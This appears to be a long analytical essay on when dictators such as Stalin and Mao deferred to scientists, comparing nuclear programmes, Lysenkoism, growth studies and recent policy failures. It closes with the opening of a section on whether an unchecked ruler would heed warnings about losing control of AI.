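Stalin and Mao left their nuclear weapons scientists' theories alone in the same years that they were overruling biologists and planners. Stalin's physicists exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949, a year after he banned genetics. In October 1958, while tens of millions of Chinese were making unusable iron, Mao's government put Nie Rongzhen, an army marshal, in charge of research on nuclear weapons and missiles. Nie's scientists exploded an atomic bomb six years later.

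### The attack on physics

Marxist philosophers were criticizing Soviet physicists long before 1948. They objected to relativity, Einstein's theory of space and time, and to quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles. Both theories came from the West. Quantum mechanics implies, for example, that nobody can know a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time. The philosophers called such ideas "idealism", which to a Marxist meant putting the mind before the material world. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) describes almost three decades of these attacks.

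According to Kojevnikov's *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), the quarrel that nearly led to a physics version of the 1948 session was mostly about jobs. Physicists at Moscow University complained that members of the Academy of Sciences monopolized journals, money and privileges. In 1944 they refused to elect Igor Tamm, one of the Academy's best theorists, to the chair he had held before the war. After Lysenko's victory they saw a chance to go further. In November 1948 the ministry of higher education drafted a request for a national conference on idealism in physics. Lysenko had won partly by keeping the Academy away, but Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, added its physicists to the participants before co-signing the request.

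The organizing committee held 41 long sessions in three months, and the university's side spoke at least three times as often as its opponents. Its main targets were influential academicians, most of them Jewish, at a time when newspapers were attacking Jews as "cosmopolitans". The draft resolution accused Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe of grovelling before the West, and Yakov Frenkel and Moisei Markov of spreading idealism. The committee told Frenkel and Markov to rewrite their speeches as confessions. It reserved a hall for 600 people and printed invitations for 21 March 1949.

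The resolution would not have banned quantum mechanics or relativity. It asked for more graduate students and research money for the universities, and the speakers spared people who worked on the bomb. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics but not which theories physicists could use. Holloway is more cautious, saying in a lecture (2017, in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*) that nobody knows what the conference would have done. Like the dispute in physics, the one in biology had been a fight between rival groups until Stalin intervened.

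On 9 April the Central Committee's Secretariat postponed the conference without setting a new date, and in October an official filed the papers with a note that it had been "canceled".

### Did Kurchatov save Soviet physics?

The usual explanation is that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the bomb project, warned Lavrentii Beria, the politician and former secret police chief who supervised it. In a version Kowalski repeats, Beria suggested purging physics of quantum mechanics and relativity, and Kurchatov answered that the bomb's design depended on both. Beria told Stalin, who cancelled the conference. In some versions, Stalin also said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later."

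The evidence for the parts of this story varies a great deal:

- Committee minutes and party records show that officials planned the conference and then called it off. According to Baxter (2009), in *We can always shoot them later*, a review of Ethan Pollock's archival history *Stalin and the Soviet Science Wars*, the records that Pollock studied do not state the reason.
- Nobody has found a document in which Kurchatov or any other physicist warned Beria in 1949. Kowalski's version comes from a book of 2001, whose author heard it from one of Kurchatov's deputies. Holloway accepted the story in his 1994 history of the Soviet bomb, but in 2017 he called it plausible and undocumented.
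- Kojevnikov found no evidence that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision, which the Secretariat made.
- Stalin's remark about shooting the physicists is hearsay. Baxter says only that he "allegedly" made it.
- In 1952 leading nuclear scientists did write to Beria about an article attacking quantum mechanics. They said it would harm the teaching of physics and so the atomic project.

Kojevnikov gives two further reasons for doubt. Nobody in Soviet politics could say, even privately, that correct philosophy might damage correct physics, and Kurchatov had little influence before he had built a bomb. The 1952 letter weakens the first reason, because in it the scientists said something very close to that. But they wrote it after three successful nuclear tests, so it doesn't show that Kurchatov would have dared to say the same in March 1949.

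Kojevnikov suspects that Sergei Vavilov worked behind the scenes to have the conference postponed. Vavilov had business with the Secretariat on the day it made that decision, because he was proposing the organizing committee's chairman for full membership of the Academy. Others have suggested that officials worried about secrecy, or that the physicists had begun to win the argument in committee. Holloway adds that such a divided committee was likely to produce a bitter public meeting.

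The bomb probably did make officials more careful with physicists. Even the university's party organization avoided criticizing anyone who was building it, which is better evidence than the story about Kurchatov. Stalin also never ruled, in 1949 or 1952, on whether quantum mechanics was correct, whereas he had edited Lysenko's biology line by line. Pechenkin finds that the campaign destroyed little research in physics or chemistry but encouraged conformity and narrowed what scientists chose to study.

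### How far Stalin trusted his physicists

Stalin gave the atomic bomb priority after Hiroshima, not because his own scientists had persuaded him of its importance. He had approved a small project in 1942, partly because of reports from spies in Britain. Beria feared that the reports were planted and distrusted scientists in general, according to The New York Review of Books. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in an account of Holloway's research, reports that as late as the summer of 1945 Soviet leaders knew a lot about the American project but felt no urgency. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and two weeks later Stalin signed an order making the bomb the country's top priority, according to Physics Today (1996).

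Even then he preferred a proven design to his own scientists' ideas. The 1949 bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which spies had described in detail. Soviet physicists had a lighter, more powerful design, but they did not test it until 1951. Pyotr Kapitza, a physicist who disliked both the copying and Beria's management, complained to Stalin in 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score. The government dismissed Kapitza from his institute the next year. So the physicists could use whatever theory the work required, but they could not choose their managers or the design of the first bomb.

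### China's weapons scientists

Mao decided to build a bomb in January 1955. Soviet engineers helped until 1960, when Khrushchev withdrew them, and in 1961 some Chinese leaders wanted to give up the programme because the country could not feed itself. Nie argued successfully for continuing. That year he also won approval for rules guaranteeing that scientists at research institutes could spend at least five-sixths of their working time on science. The guarantee mattered because political meetings could take up half the week. From late 1962 Zhou Enlai chaired a special commission that could order any ministry to supply what the weapons scientists needed.

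Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), treats China as a model of good management under a bad system. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects three reviews of the book and a reply in which Hymans credits Nie with protecting his scientists from the interference common everywhere else in Mao's China. Hymans calls Mao's enthusiasm both a blessing and a curse, because it brought money as well as meddling. The programme did best while Liu Shaoqi and other leaders who favoured orderly administration were dominant, and it suffered when Mao's faction was.

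During the Great Leap in 1958, officials also told villagers to dig and refine uranium ore with improvised equipment, much as they were making iron. John Lewis and Xue Litai report in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) that this produced about 150 tonnes of uranium concentrate and saved time. Unlike backyard iron, the concentrate went to specialists who could purify it.

Nie and Zhou could not protect everyone during the Cultural Revolution. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, while Red Guards were fighting in the cities. A year later, members of a political faction beat Yao Tongbin to death. He was a leading expert on missile materials, and Zhou then ordered officials to list other key scientists and guard them. The submarine-launched missile project suffered most and had its first success only in 1982. Gaurav Kampani, one of Hymans's reviewers, points out that the project kept having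 trouble for nearly two decades after Mao died, so Mao's interference can't be the whole explanation.

### Stalin and the linguists

Stalin intervened in linguistics, and most linguists gained from it. Nikolai Marr had taught that all languages grew out of four original syllables and that a language belongs to a social class. His followers ran the field for about two decades with the party's support. Evgenii Polivanov openly opposed them in 1929. He lost his posts, and the state shot him in 1938. *The "Ancient Indian Language" in the 1950 Linguistic Discussion in the USSR* cites him as one of the best-known tragic examples of what happened to Marr's critics.

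Stalin broke the monopoly of Marr's followers in linguistics in three issues of *Pravda* between June and August 1950. In *Marxism and Problems of Linguistics*, Stalin (1950) admitted that he was no expert on language but claimed Marxism in the social sciences as his own field. He relied mainly on Arnold Chikobava, a Georgian linguist who had criticized Marr for years. Deutscher (1950) quotes Stalin's complaint that Marr's followers had dismissed good researchers for the slightest criticism and given posts to people for their loyalty. Lysenko's followers were doing the same in biology, with Stalin's approval.

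Linguists could now return to the comparative method, which traces how languages descend from a common ancestor by matching their sounds and grammar. In Estonia, Paul Ariste had to promote Marr's theory in 1949 and denounce it in 1950. *Linguistic discourse of Stalinism* describes working conditions after that as more or less normal, except that everyone had to cite Stalin's ideas. Matthews (1955), in *Developments in Soviet Linguistics since the Crisis of 1950*, observed that Stalin's name was still appearing in linguists' footnotes two years after his death.

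Stalin chose the better side, but his method was much the same as in biology. He listened to a scholar he trusted, made up his own mind and announced the answer. That method gave him no way to tell that Chikobava was right and Lysenko was wrong. Holloway reads the articles as the work of a man who had claimed authority over science and now wondered how he could know he was right. The linguists also had to wait twenty years for him to take an interest.

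### Rulers who wanted a bomb and failed

The record of nuclear weapons programs suggests that rulers don't always defer to experts, even when they badly need what the experts make. If they did, every dictator who wanted a bomb should have managed his physicists well. By Hymans's count, which McAllister and colleagues summarize, all seven states that seriously tried to build a bomb before 1970 succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that tried later, only three succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. The later states should have found it easier, because they could learn from decades of published physics.

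Hymans blames management, arguing that scientists work well if they have enough resources, control their own work and feel committed to the project, usually out of national pride. Leaders can interfere freely where officials hold their posts by the ruler's favour, but find it hard to do so in states with strong, rule-bound institutions. In Yugoslavia, Josip Broz Tito's programme was poorly organized and lost its scientists to the West. When he ordered a bomb after India's nuclear test of 1974, his generals could not produce one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

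His reviewers argue most about Iraq. Hymans says Saddam Hussein always kept the scientists under tight control, which became suffocating in 1987, when his son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over. Kampani replies that Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they achieved little. In Kampani's account, the programme failed under an expert whom nobody checked, the scientists' leader Jafar Dhia Jafar. He kept his teams from talking to one another and insisted on his own design for a key part of the uranium enrichment machines, although the Americans had a design that worked.

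Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a similar conclusion in *Unclear Physics* (2016), a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes based partly on interviews with the scientists. She argues that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened their states to stay in power, so they had few officials who could judge or supervise technical work. In Iraq the scientists could work for years without clear direction while reporting progress. The programme sped up after 1987, when the leadership demanded results, but the 1991 Gulf War stopped it. Gaddafi had dismantled so much of Libya's administration that his programme lacked competent engineers and managers. He bought centrifuges for enriching uranium from a Pakistani-run smuggling network, and inspectors found many parts still in their crates after he gave up the programme in 2003.

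These books disagree about whether Saddam interfered too much or supervised too little, and the evidence for the years before 1987 favours the second view. They agree that wanting a bomb was not enough. Hymans's theory has trouble explaining the Soviet Union and China, which both succeeded quickly without the institutions he considers important. He answers that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people, such as Nie, can overcome. That is reasonable for China, but if one good manager can make up for a bad system, the theory is hard to test.

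### What made the difference

A bomb test is clearer evidence than a harvest, because harvests also depend on the weather. Suppose a farming method lowers yields by 5 percent, and weather moves them up or down by about 20 percent in a typical year. The harvest will then be below normal in 60 percent of years, instead of 50. A ruler who thinks the method has an even chance of being harmful should become only 55 percent sure after one poor harvest. Now suppose he is equally unsure about a bomb design, and that a sound design works nine times in ten and an unsound one works once in a hundred. One failed test should make him 91 percent sure that the design is unsound. He also doesn't need a local official to tell him whether the bomb exploded.

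The speed of the test mattered less. Stalin's physicists took four years to produce an explosion and Mao's took almost ten, while wheat can be tested every summer. As Stalin waited, Beria could check the physicists' reports against stolen American documents. Saddam had no similar check and could not tell how far his scientists had got.

The American bomb helped physicists a great deal, since nobody could call nuclear physics useless after Hiroshima. But Soviet leaders could also see that American farmers were planting most of the Corn Belt with hybrid maize, which breeders had developed using genetics, and Stalin banned genetics anyway. Holloway notes that farms need new hybrid seed every year, and that the Soviet countryside was too chaotic for it to be distributed. Khrushchev bought hybrid seed from an Iowa farmer in 1955 but continued to back Lysenko. Foreign success seems to persuade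 rulers to copy a product, especially one that could be used against them, without making them trust the scientists who understand it.

The ruler's need for a result does little by itself to explain why Stalin and Mao deferred to scientists. Stalin wanted more wheat and Mao wanted more steel at least as openly as either wanted a bomb. Need made them generous, but it also made them impatient, and therefore receptive to anyone who promised quick results.

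Soviet physicists were lucky that nobody promised Stalin a faster bomb. The professors who attacked them wanted their jobs but had no other way to split the atom. Lysenko, by contrast, promised new crop varieties in half the time, and the most ambitious Chinese officials promised ten times the usual harvest. Leaders can fall for such promises in nuclear research too. In 1951 Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, announced that Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist working for him on an island in Patagonia, had produced controlled nuclear fusion, which no country had achieved. Perón had funded a large laboratory on Richter's word. The following year he let an independent group of Argentine physicists inspect it. They found that Richter's claims were false, and Perón closed the laboratory less than two years after his announcement.

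The Soviet and Chinese successes both had powerful protectors, but so did Lysenko, and Hussein Kamel was as powerful as anyone in Iraq except Saddam. Nie was useful because he kept politics out of the laboratories. Beria frightened his scientists, but he would have to answer to Stalin if the bomb failed, so he had good reason to let them use theories that worked. A minister of agriculture had less reason to do so, because he could usually blame a bad harvest on the weather or saboteurs.

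The weapons scientists may also have benefited from not having to contradict a theory that either ruler cherished. Mao did have opinions about physics. In 1955 he told the physicist Qian Sanqiang that protons and neutrons must be made of smaller parts, because Marxist philosophy held that matter is always divisible. He happened to be right, but bomb designers didn't need to settle the question. Stalin's belief in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, by contrast, bore directly on the work of wheat breeders.

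In all the weapons cases, the experts were helping the ruler get something he already wanted. Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, found that this trust gave him little influence when he objected to testing. In 1958 he published an estimate that fallout would eventually kill about 10,000 people for every megaton exploded in the atmosphere. In July 1961 he asked Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. That October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons. The decision to test was political, but Sakharov was an expert on the technical question of how many people the fallout would kill.

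As happened in linguistics, experts can win without any of these advantages if the ruler happens to listen to the right person. But they can count on deference only when four conditions hold. The ruler must want what they are making, and he must be able to see for himself whether it works. Until then, he needs an independent check on them, so that neither they nor a rival can win him over with promises. Someone powerful must also stand to gain more from the result than from interfering. Experts who warn of a disaster that has never happened, such as a loss of control over AI, lack the most important of these conditions, because they cannot show the ruler anything he wants.

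## Whether unchecked rulers make worse technical decisions than checked ones

Stalin and Mao overruled some experts and deferred to others, so their records alone don't show how much unchecked power contributed to their mistakes. Lysenkoism and the Great Leap Forward are also a biased sample, because they are famous for ending badly. Historians have little to write about when a dictator approves a sensible drainage plan or when officials quietly ignore his foolish order.

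Suppose a hundred dictators and a hundred elected leaders each make ten serious technical mistakes. The elected governments drop most of theirs early, and only 2 of their 1,000 mistakes become catastrophes, compared with 20 of the dictators' 1,000. Someone who has heard only of the 22 catastrophes will think dictators make such mistakes ten times as often, although both groups made the same number.

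The mistakes of elected governments are easy to forget. In 1947 Britain's Labour government began clearing bush in Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) to grow groundnuts on about three million acres, without first running a proper pilot project. The clay soil baked hard, the machinery broke down, and the government gave up in 1951 after losing some £36 million. Nobody starved as a result, and few people outside Britain and Tanzania remember the scheme.

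Accounts of dictators' failures also leave out their successes. In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) list Communist China among the autocracies where people lived unusually long for their income, and they consider its health and education record more impressive under Mao than under his successors.

A fair comparison has to include successes as well as failures. Economists have mostly compared economic growth, because nearly every country measures it. Growth is a crude guide to technical judgment, since it also depends on wars, oil prices and corruption.

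### Leaders who died in office

Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so growth before and after a change of leader is hard to interpret. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, and tested whether the change was unusually large for that country.

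Economic growth changed sharply after some of the leaders' deaths. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in an air crash in 1986. China's grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after him. Across all 57 deaths, the variance of the changes in growth was 31 percent higher than it would have been if leaders made no difference.

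The size of the leaders' effect follows from that figure:

*θ* = *σ* √[(*J* − 1)/*T*]

Here *J* is the actual variance divided by the variance expected by chance (1.31), *σ* is the usual year-to-year variation in growth (about 6 percentage points) and *T* is the number of years in each average (5). By this formula, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. The formula assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to his successor's.

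Jones and Olken's estimate rises to 2.1 points for autocrats, and they found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

On average, growth hardly changed after a leader died, because some countries did better and others did worse. The next ruler is often another autocrat, so this average doesn't show that autocrats govern as well as democrats. The study measures how much autocrats differ from one another, not what a country would gain from courts and elections.

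The difference between autocrats and democrats may also depend on which edition of the growth statistics is used. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) reports that when Johnson and colleagues repeated the study in 2013 with a newer edition, they found that democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not, the opposite of the original result. Only 22 of the leaders who died were democrats, so a few revised figures could greatly change the result.

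In *Leader Value Added* (2020), a later version, Easterly and Pennings estimated the contributions of 646 leaders who had held office for at least three years. They could not distinguish 93 percent of these leaders from an average one. The standard deviation of leaders' effects was 1.35 percentage points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

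Their figures also suggest that luck is much of the reason dictators seem to make so much difference. In autocracies, annual growth varies by about 5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the leader or the country's lasting characteristics, compared with 2.6 in democracies. Over six years, luck alone will therefore typically move an autocrat's average growth rate up or down by about 2 points, and a democratic leader's by 1.1. If leaders' own effects vary by 1.35 points, luck accounts for around 70 percent of the variance in what autocrats appear to achieve in six years.

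### A worse average or a wider spread

Unchecked rulers could make worse decisions on average than checked ones, or their decisions could vary more in quality. More variation can be harmful even if the average is the same. Suppose villagers each need 200 kilograms of grain a year. A cautious policy gives them 250 every year, while a bold one gives them 350 in half the years and 150 in the rest. Both average 250, but under the bold policy people go hungry in the bad years unless they can store enough grain from the good ones.

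The evidence that economic performance varies more among autocracies than among democracies is fairly consistent. Besley and Kudamatsu compared 313 regimes that had lasted at least five years and found more very good and more very bad performers among the autocracies. They counted 35 autocratic regimes in the top fifth for growth, 21 of which still qualified after they adjusted for the country's usual growth, its initial poverty and any recovery from an earlier collapse. Knutsen's *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (2018) finds the same pattern in data from more than 180 states going back to 1789. But the autocracies' greater year-to-year volatility must account for part of this variation.

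Average growth is also lower under one-man rule. Blattman and colleagues report that from 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in autocracies run by parties or other institutions, and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. One extra percentage point a year for fifty years makes a country 64 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. But these are raw averages. After adjusting for other differences between countries, the researchers find a growth penalty under some measures of personalism but not others, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute. When the penalty appears, it is concentrated in personalist regimes.

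That is moderate evidence that unchecked rulers are worse for growth, but weaker evidence that they make more technical mistakes. Blattman and colleagues link the growth penalty to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A businessman who expects the president's family to seize a new factory won't build it, even if the president has good engineers.

Checks other than elections can also be useful. Besley and Kudamatsu argue that autocracies do well when a group of insiders can replace a bad leader without losing power themselves. In China after 1976, senior party leaders eased out Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, and later dismissed two general secretaries. The researchers found that successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones, although Franco's Spain, which they count as successful, doesn't fit the theory well.

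### Famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen makes the best-known case that political checks prevent disasters. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he writes that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India had famines under British rule, the last in 1943, but none after it became a multiparty democracy. Botswana, although poor, avoided famine during severe drought in the early 1980s. Sen argues that famines are easy to prevent, because a government can give hungry people paid work so they can buy food. A government that faces elections and newspapers has a strong reason to do this.

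Critics have found possible exceptions, including the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these count depends on what "substantial" means. Estimates for Malawi range from several hundred deaths to a few thousand, far fewer than in the famines Sen cites from non-democracies. Plümper and Neumayer (2009), in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, explain why an elected government might let people starve. Relief is expensive, and a government may lose little support by doing nothing if only a small part of the population is starving. They conclude that famines can kill people in democracies but probably kill fewer than in autocracies, and data from 1972 to 2000 support this.

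Alex de Waal, who studies famines, emphasizes information. His *Famine in the Dark* (2025) maps recent famines and other crises with very high death tolls, and finds that the authorities restricted humanitarian data collection in nearly all of them. The exception was Madagascar, where drought was the cause and far fewer people died. Censorship may not have caused all of these famines, since a government at war often starves people and silences reporters at the same time. According to *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008), de Waal also thinks democracy isn't enough to prevent famine without a political "anti-famine contract", in which people expect relief and punish leaders who fail to provide it.

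The protection seems to work much better against sudden disasters than slow ones. In their 1989 book *Hunger and Public Action*, Jean Drèze and Sen compared India's ordinary death rate, 12 per thousand, with China's, 7 per thousand. Given India's population then, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year, so every eight years ordinary poverty and disease killed as many extra people in India as the famine had killed in China. Indian voters and newspapers did not force their governments to prevent those deaths.

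### South Africa's AIDS policy

Recent cases in which a leader rejected expert advice are more direct evidence about technical judgment than growth or famine deaths, which depend on much else. The four cases below are also well known because they went badly, so they show what happened after such mistakes but not how often leaders make them.

Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, doubted that HIV causes AIDS. He was the most constrained of the four leaders because South Africa had free elections, a critical press and a powerful Constitutional Court. In October 1999 he told parliament that AZT, a drug that stops HIV from multiplying, was dangerously toxic. The next year he appointed an advisory panel that included scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors then signed the Durban Declaration, a statement of the evidence that it does.

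The government also restricted nevirapine to two public test sites in each province, although the drug roughly halved the chance that a mother would pass HIV to her baby and the manufacturer had offered it for free. The Treatment Action Campaign, an organization of patients and their supporters, sued, and in July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift the restrictions. The cabinet approved a national treatment plan in November 2003, four years after Mbeki's speech, and public clinics began treating patients the following year. His health minister, who promoted garlic and beetroot for people with HIV, kept her job until the governing party forced Mbeki out in 2008, mainly because of a power struggle unrelated to AIDS.

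Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005 and led to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. The people who died lost an average of 6.7 years of life. By 2005 South Africa was treating 23 percent of the people who needed the drugs, compared with 85 percent in Botswana and 71 percent in Namibia. The researchers assumed that South Africa could have reached 50 percent. The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead compared the country with its own Western Cape province, which had defied the national policy, and estimated 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both numbers depend on how quickly clinics could have expanded, but the two comparisons gave similar results, which is reassuring.

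National life expectancy would be a poor way to judge the policy. Besley and Kudamatsu calculated that South Africans lived 19 years less than people in other countries with similar incomes. The gap was 30 years in Botswana, even though it treated far more of its patients. These gaps mostly reflect how many people had caught the virus.

### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

Gotabaya Rajapaksa won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2019 after promising to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In October 2020 parliament greatly increased his powers. The following spring he banned imports of chemical fertilizer and pesticides with almost immediate effect, partly to save scarce foreign currency.

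Agricultural scientists warned that harvests would fall sharply. Rice needs a lot of nitrogen, and compost contains little. Adding 100 kilograms of nitrogen to a hectare takes about 217 kilograms of urea, a common chemical fertilizer, or nearly seven tonnes of compost containing 1.5 percent nitrogen. Most of the nitrogen in compost reaches the crop too slowly, and the country could not produce or transport so much compost in one season.

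Critics could speak publicly, though one of them, Buddhi Marambe, a crop scientist at the University of Peradeniya, lost his places on government committees as a result. Farmers protested, food prices rose, and in late November 2021 the government lifted the ban, less than seven months after it took effect. The next month Rajapaksa dismissed the agriculture ministry's most senior civil servant, who had just warned of food shortages.

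The harm outlasted the ban because farmers had already sown the main rice crop and the country had too little foreign currency to buy much fertilizer. UN agencies put the 2022 rice harvest 42 percent below the previous year's. In April 2022 Rajapaksa admitted the ban had been a mistake. In July protesters angry about the wider economic collapse drove him from office.

### Turkish interest rates

When a central bank raises interest rates, people borrow and spend less, and investors have more reason to hold the currency. Both tend to slow inflation. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's president since 2014, believes instead that high interest rates cause inflation. In September 2018, with the lira collapsing, he called publicly for lower rates. Hours later the central bank raised its main rate from 17.75 to 24 percent.

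A July 2018 decree made it easier for Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to replace the central bank's governor, and he dismissed three between 2019 and 2021. He fired the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the interest rate to 19 percent. Ağbal's successor began cutting the rate in September 2021, and by February 2023 it was 8.5 percent. Annual inflation rose from about 20 percent to a peak of 85 percent in October 2022. Energy prices were rising in other countries too, but inflation in the euro area that month was less than 11 percent.

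Economists and opposition politicians could object, and voters could remove Erdoğan, but courts and most large media companies no longer constrained him much. He also replaced the head of the statistics agency in January 2022, weeks after it reported the highest inflation in nineteen years. Voters re-elected him in May 2023. He ended the low-rate policy only after that, when it had lasted 21 months and foreign reserves were running low, and appointed a new finance minister and central bank governor. By March 2024 the bank had raised the rate to 50 percent.

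Erdoğan's push for low interest rates was partly a choice of goals. Turkey's economy grew by about 11 percent in 2021, and a president may accept some inflation to keep people in work. But Erdoğan also predicted that low rates would bring inflation down, a technical claim that turned out to be wrong.

It is unclear how typical Turkey is. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed noticeably after autocrats died but not after democrats did, which suggests that individual autocrats often shape monetary policy. But Blattman and colleagues found no robust difference in how often personalist regimes had inflation crises.

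### Zero-Covid in China

From early 2020 China tried to stop every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Before vaccines were available, most of China's epidemiologists supported strict control, and it probably saved a great many lives. According to VoxDev, people in China have compared this "zero-Covid" policy with the campaign against sparrows, but the comparison is unfair to the policy's first two years.

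The case for zero-Covid weakened in 2022, when the Omicron variant spread too fast for lockdowns to contain without doing too much harm. Reopening immediately would have been dangerous too. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai calculated that an uncontrolled wave could kill about 1.55 million people, roughly three-quarters of them unvaccinated and over 60. The obvious preparation was to vaccinate the elderly. In April Zhong Nanshan, the country's most famous respiratory doctor, co-wrote an article saying that China could not pursue zero-Covid indefinitely and needed an orderly reopening. A Chinese version soon disappeared from the internet. In May the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable, and censors removed his remarks as well.

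No institution could overrule Xi Jinping, who defended the policy at the party congress in October. By November only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. Outbreaks were escaping control and the economy was suffering. Protests broke out in several cities after a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, where residents blamed lockdown barriers for slowing the rescue. On 7 December, eight months after Zhong's article, the government dropped most of its restrictions.

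The virus then spread through most of the country in the middle of winter. The government reported about 83,000 deaths in hospitals by early February. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people over 30, although they relied on obituaries from three universities and on internet searches. Some of those people would have died no matter how China reopened. Others died because the government had delayed preparing and then reversed itself almost overnight, which was easier for a ruler who didn't have to persuade a legislature.

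### Do checks prevent mistakes or shorten them?

| Policy | Who could stop the leader | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ban on genetics | Only colleagues willing to depose him | 16 years | Khrushchev's fall |
| Killing sparrows | Nobody, in practice | About 2 years | Lost grain and insect damage |
| South African AIDS policy | Courts, voters, party and press | 4 years, until the treatment plan | Campaigners, a court order and the cabinet |
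| Turkish rate cuts | Mainly voters | 21 months | Shortage of foreign reserves |
| Zero-Covid, after Zhong's article | Nobody, in practice | 8 months | Spread of the virus, economic losses and protests |
| Sri Lankan fertilizer ban | Voters, a weakened parliament and press | Under 7 months | Farmers' protests and food prices |

South Africa took longer to correct its policy than any of the other three recent cases, and twice as long as Mao took to end the killing of sparrows, even though its president faced the most checks. Checks alone therefore don't determine how long a technical mistake lasts. How quickly the harm appears seems to matter at least as much. A rice crop without fertilizer fails in one season, and a currency can fall in a day. Untreated HIV usually takes about ten years to kill, so new infections in 1999 did not hurt Mbeki at the next election. The damage from the Soviet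 ban on genetics was even harder to see.

Still, six cases are too few to settle the matter, and the selection problem affects them too. When a checked government drops a bad policy within weeks, hardly anyone remembers it. The famous mistakes of checked governments are therefore likely to be those that lasted unusually long, which makes checks look less effective than they are.

The best evidence that checks prevent mistakes comes from Turkey. Erdoğan held the same theory about interest rates in 2018 and 2021, but the central bank raised rates despite his objections in 2018 and had a governor willing to cut them in 2021. The comparison is imperfect because the lira was in more immediate danger in 2018. In South Africa, the Western Cape departed from national AIDS policy, which spared part of the country the full effects of Mbeki's mistake. But South Africa's courts, newspapers and opposition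 parties did not prevent the mistake, and Britain's parliament did not prevent the groundnut scheme.

There is more evidence that checks shorten mistakes or limit the harm. South Africa's Constitutional Court forced the government to provide nevirapine while Mbeki was still in office. Sen's argument about famine is largely about this too. Democracies also have droughts and bad food policies, but their governments usually respond before very many people die. In China, Sen writes, the policies behind the famine "remained uncorrected for three full years."

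Studies of growth can't separate preventing foolish policies from reversing them quickly. Whether parliament blocks such a policy or the government drops it after six months, average growth over the next five years will look much the same. Historians also struggle to detect prevention, because a minister who expects to lose in court may never propose the policy.

On balance, the evidence suggests that checks on rulers mainly help end mistakes sooner. It is moderately strong for famine but weak for technical decisions in general, where it rests on a handful of cases. Checks probably also prevent some mistakes, but nobody has measured how many.

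Ending a bad policy sooner can prevent most of its harm if the harm grows each year. Suppose a policy does 1 unit of harm in its first year and the amount doubles every year after that. Over four years it does 15 units. If the government stops it after two years, it does 3, a reduction of 80 percent, whereas preventing half of all such policies would reduce the total harm by 50 percent. But if a policy does all its harm on the first day, ending it sooner doesn't help, and only a check that works in advance, as the Turkish central bank's did in 2018, would reduce the harm.

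## Whether an unchecked ruler would heed warnings about AI

Because nobody could reverse a loss of control over AI, a government would have to act on a warning before there is much to see. There are four reasons to expect an unchecked ruler to fail at this:

1. He hears fewer unwelcome warnings than other leaders do.
2. Nobody can stop him from overriding the warnings he does hear.
3. Warnings about AI are unusually easy to override.
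4. If he is wrong, he may get no chance to correct the mistake.

If all of this is right, putting such a ruler in charge of powerful AI makes a loss of control more likely. Each premise contains some truth, but parts of the argument apply almost as well to presidents and prime ministers.

### Which warnings reach him

Advisers take the least risk when a warning fits something the ruler already fears. An AI system that obeys nobody doesn't obey the ruler either, so a scientist can raise the danger in general terms without criticizing him. Telling him to stop a project he has praised in public is much riskier. Mao accepted a report on sparrows a few months after he had punished Peng Dehuai for a letter criticizing the Great Leap Forward as a whole.

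An unchecked ruler might know a lot about AI risk and still not hear that a particular system is dangerous. Engineers would probably notice first, and their report might have to pass through a project manager, a laboratory director, a ministry and the ruler's staff. If each of the four passes on bad news 80 percent of the time, it reaches the ruler 41 percent of the time, or 81 percent if each passes it on 95 percent of the time.

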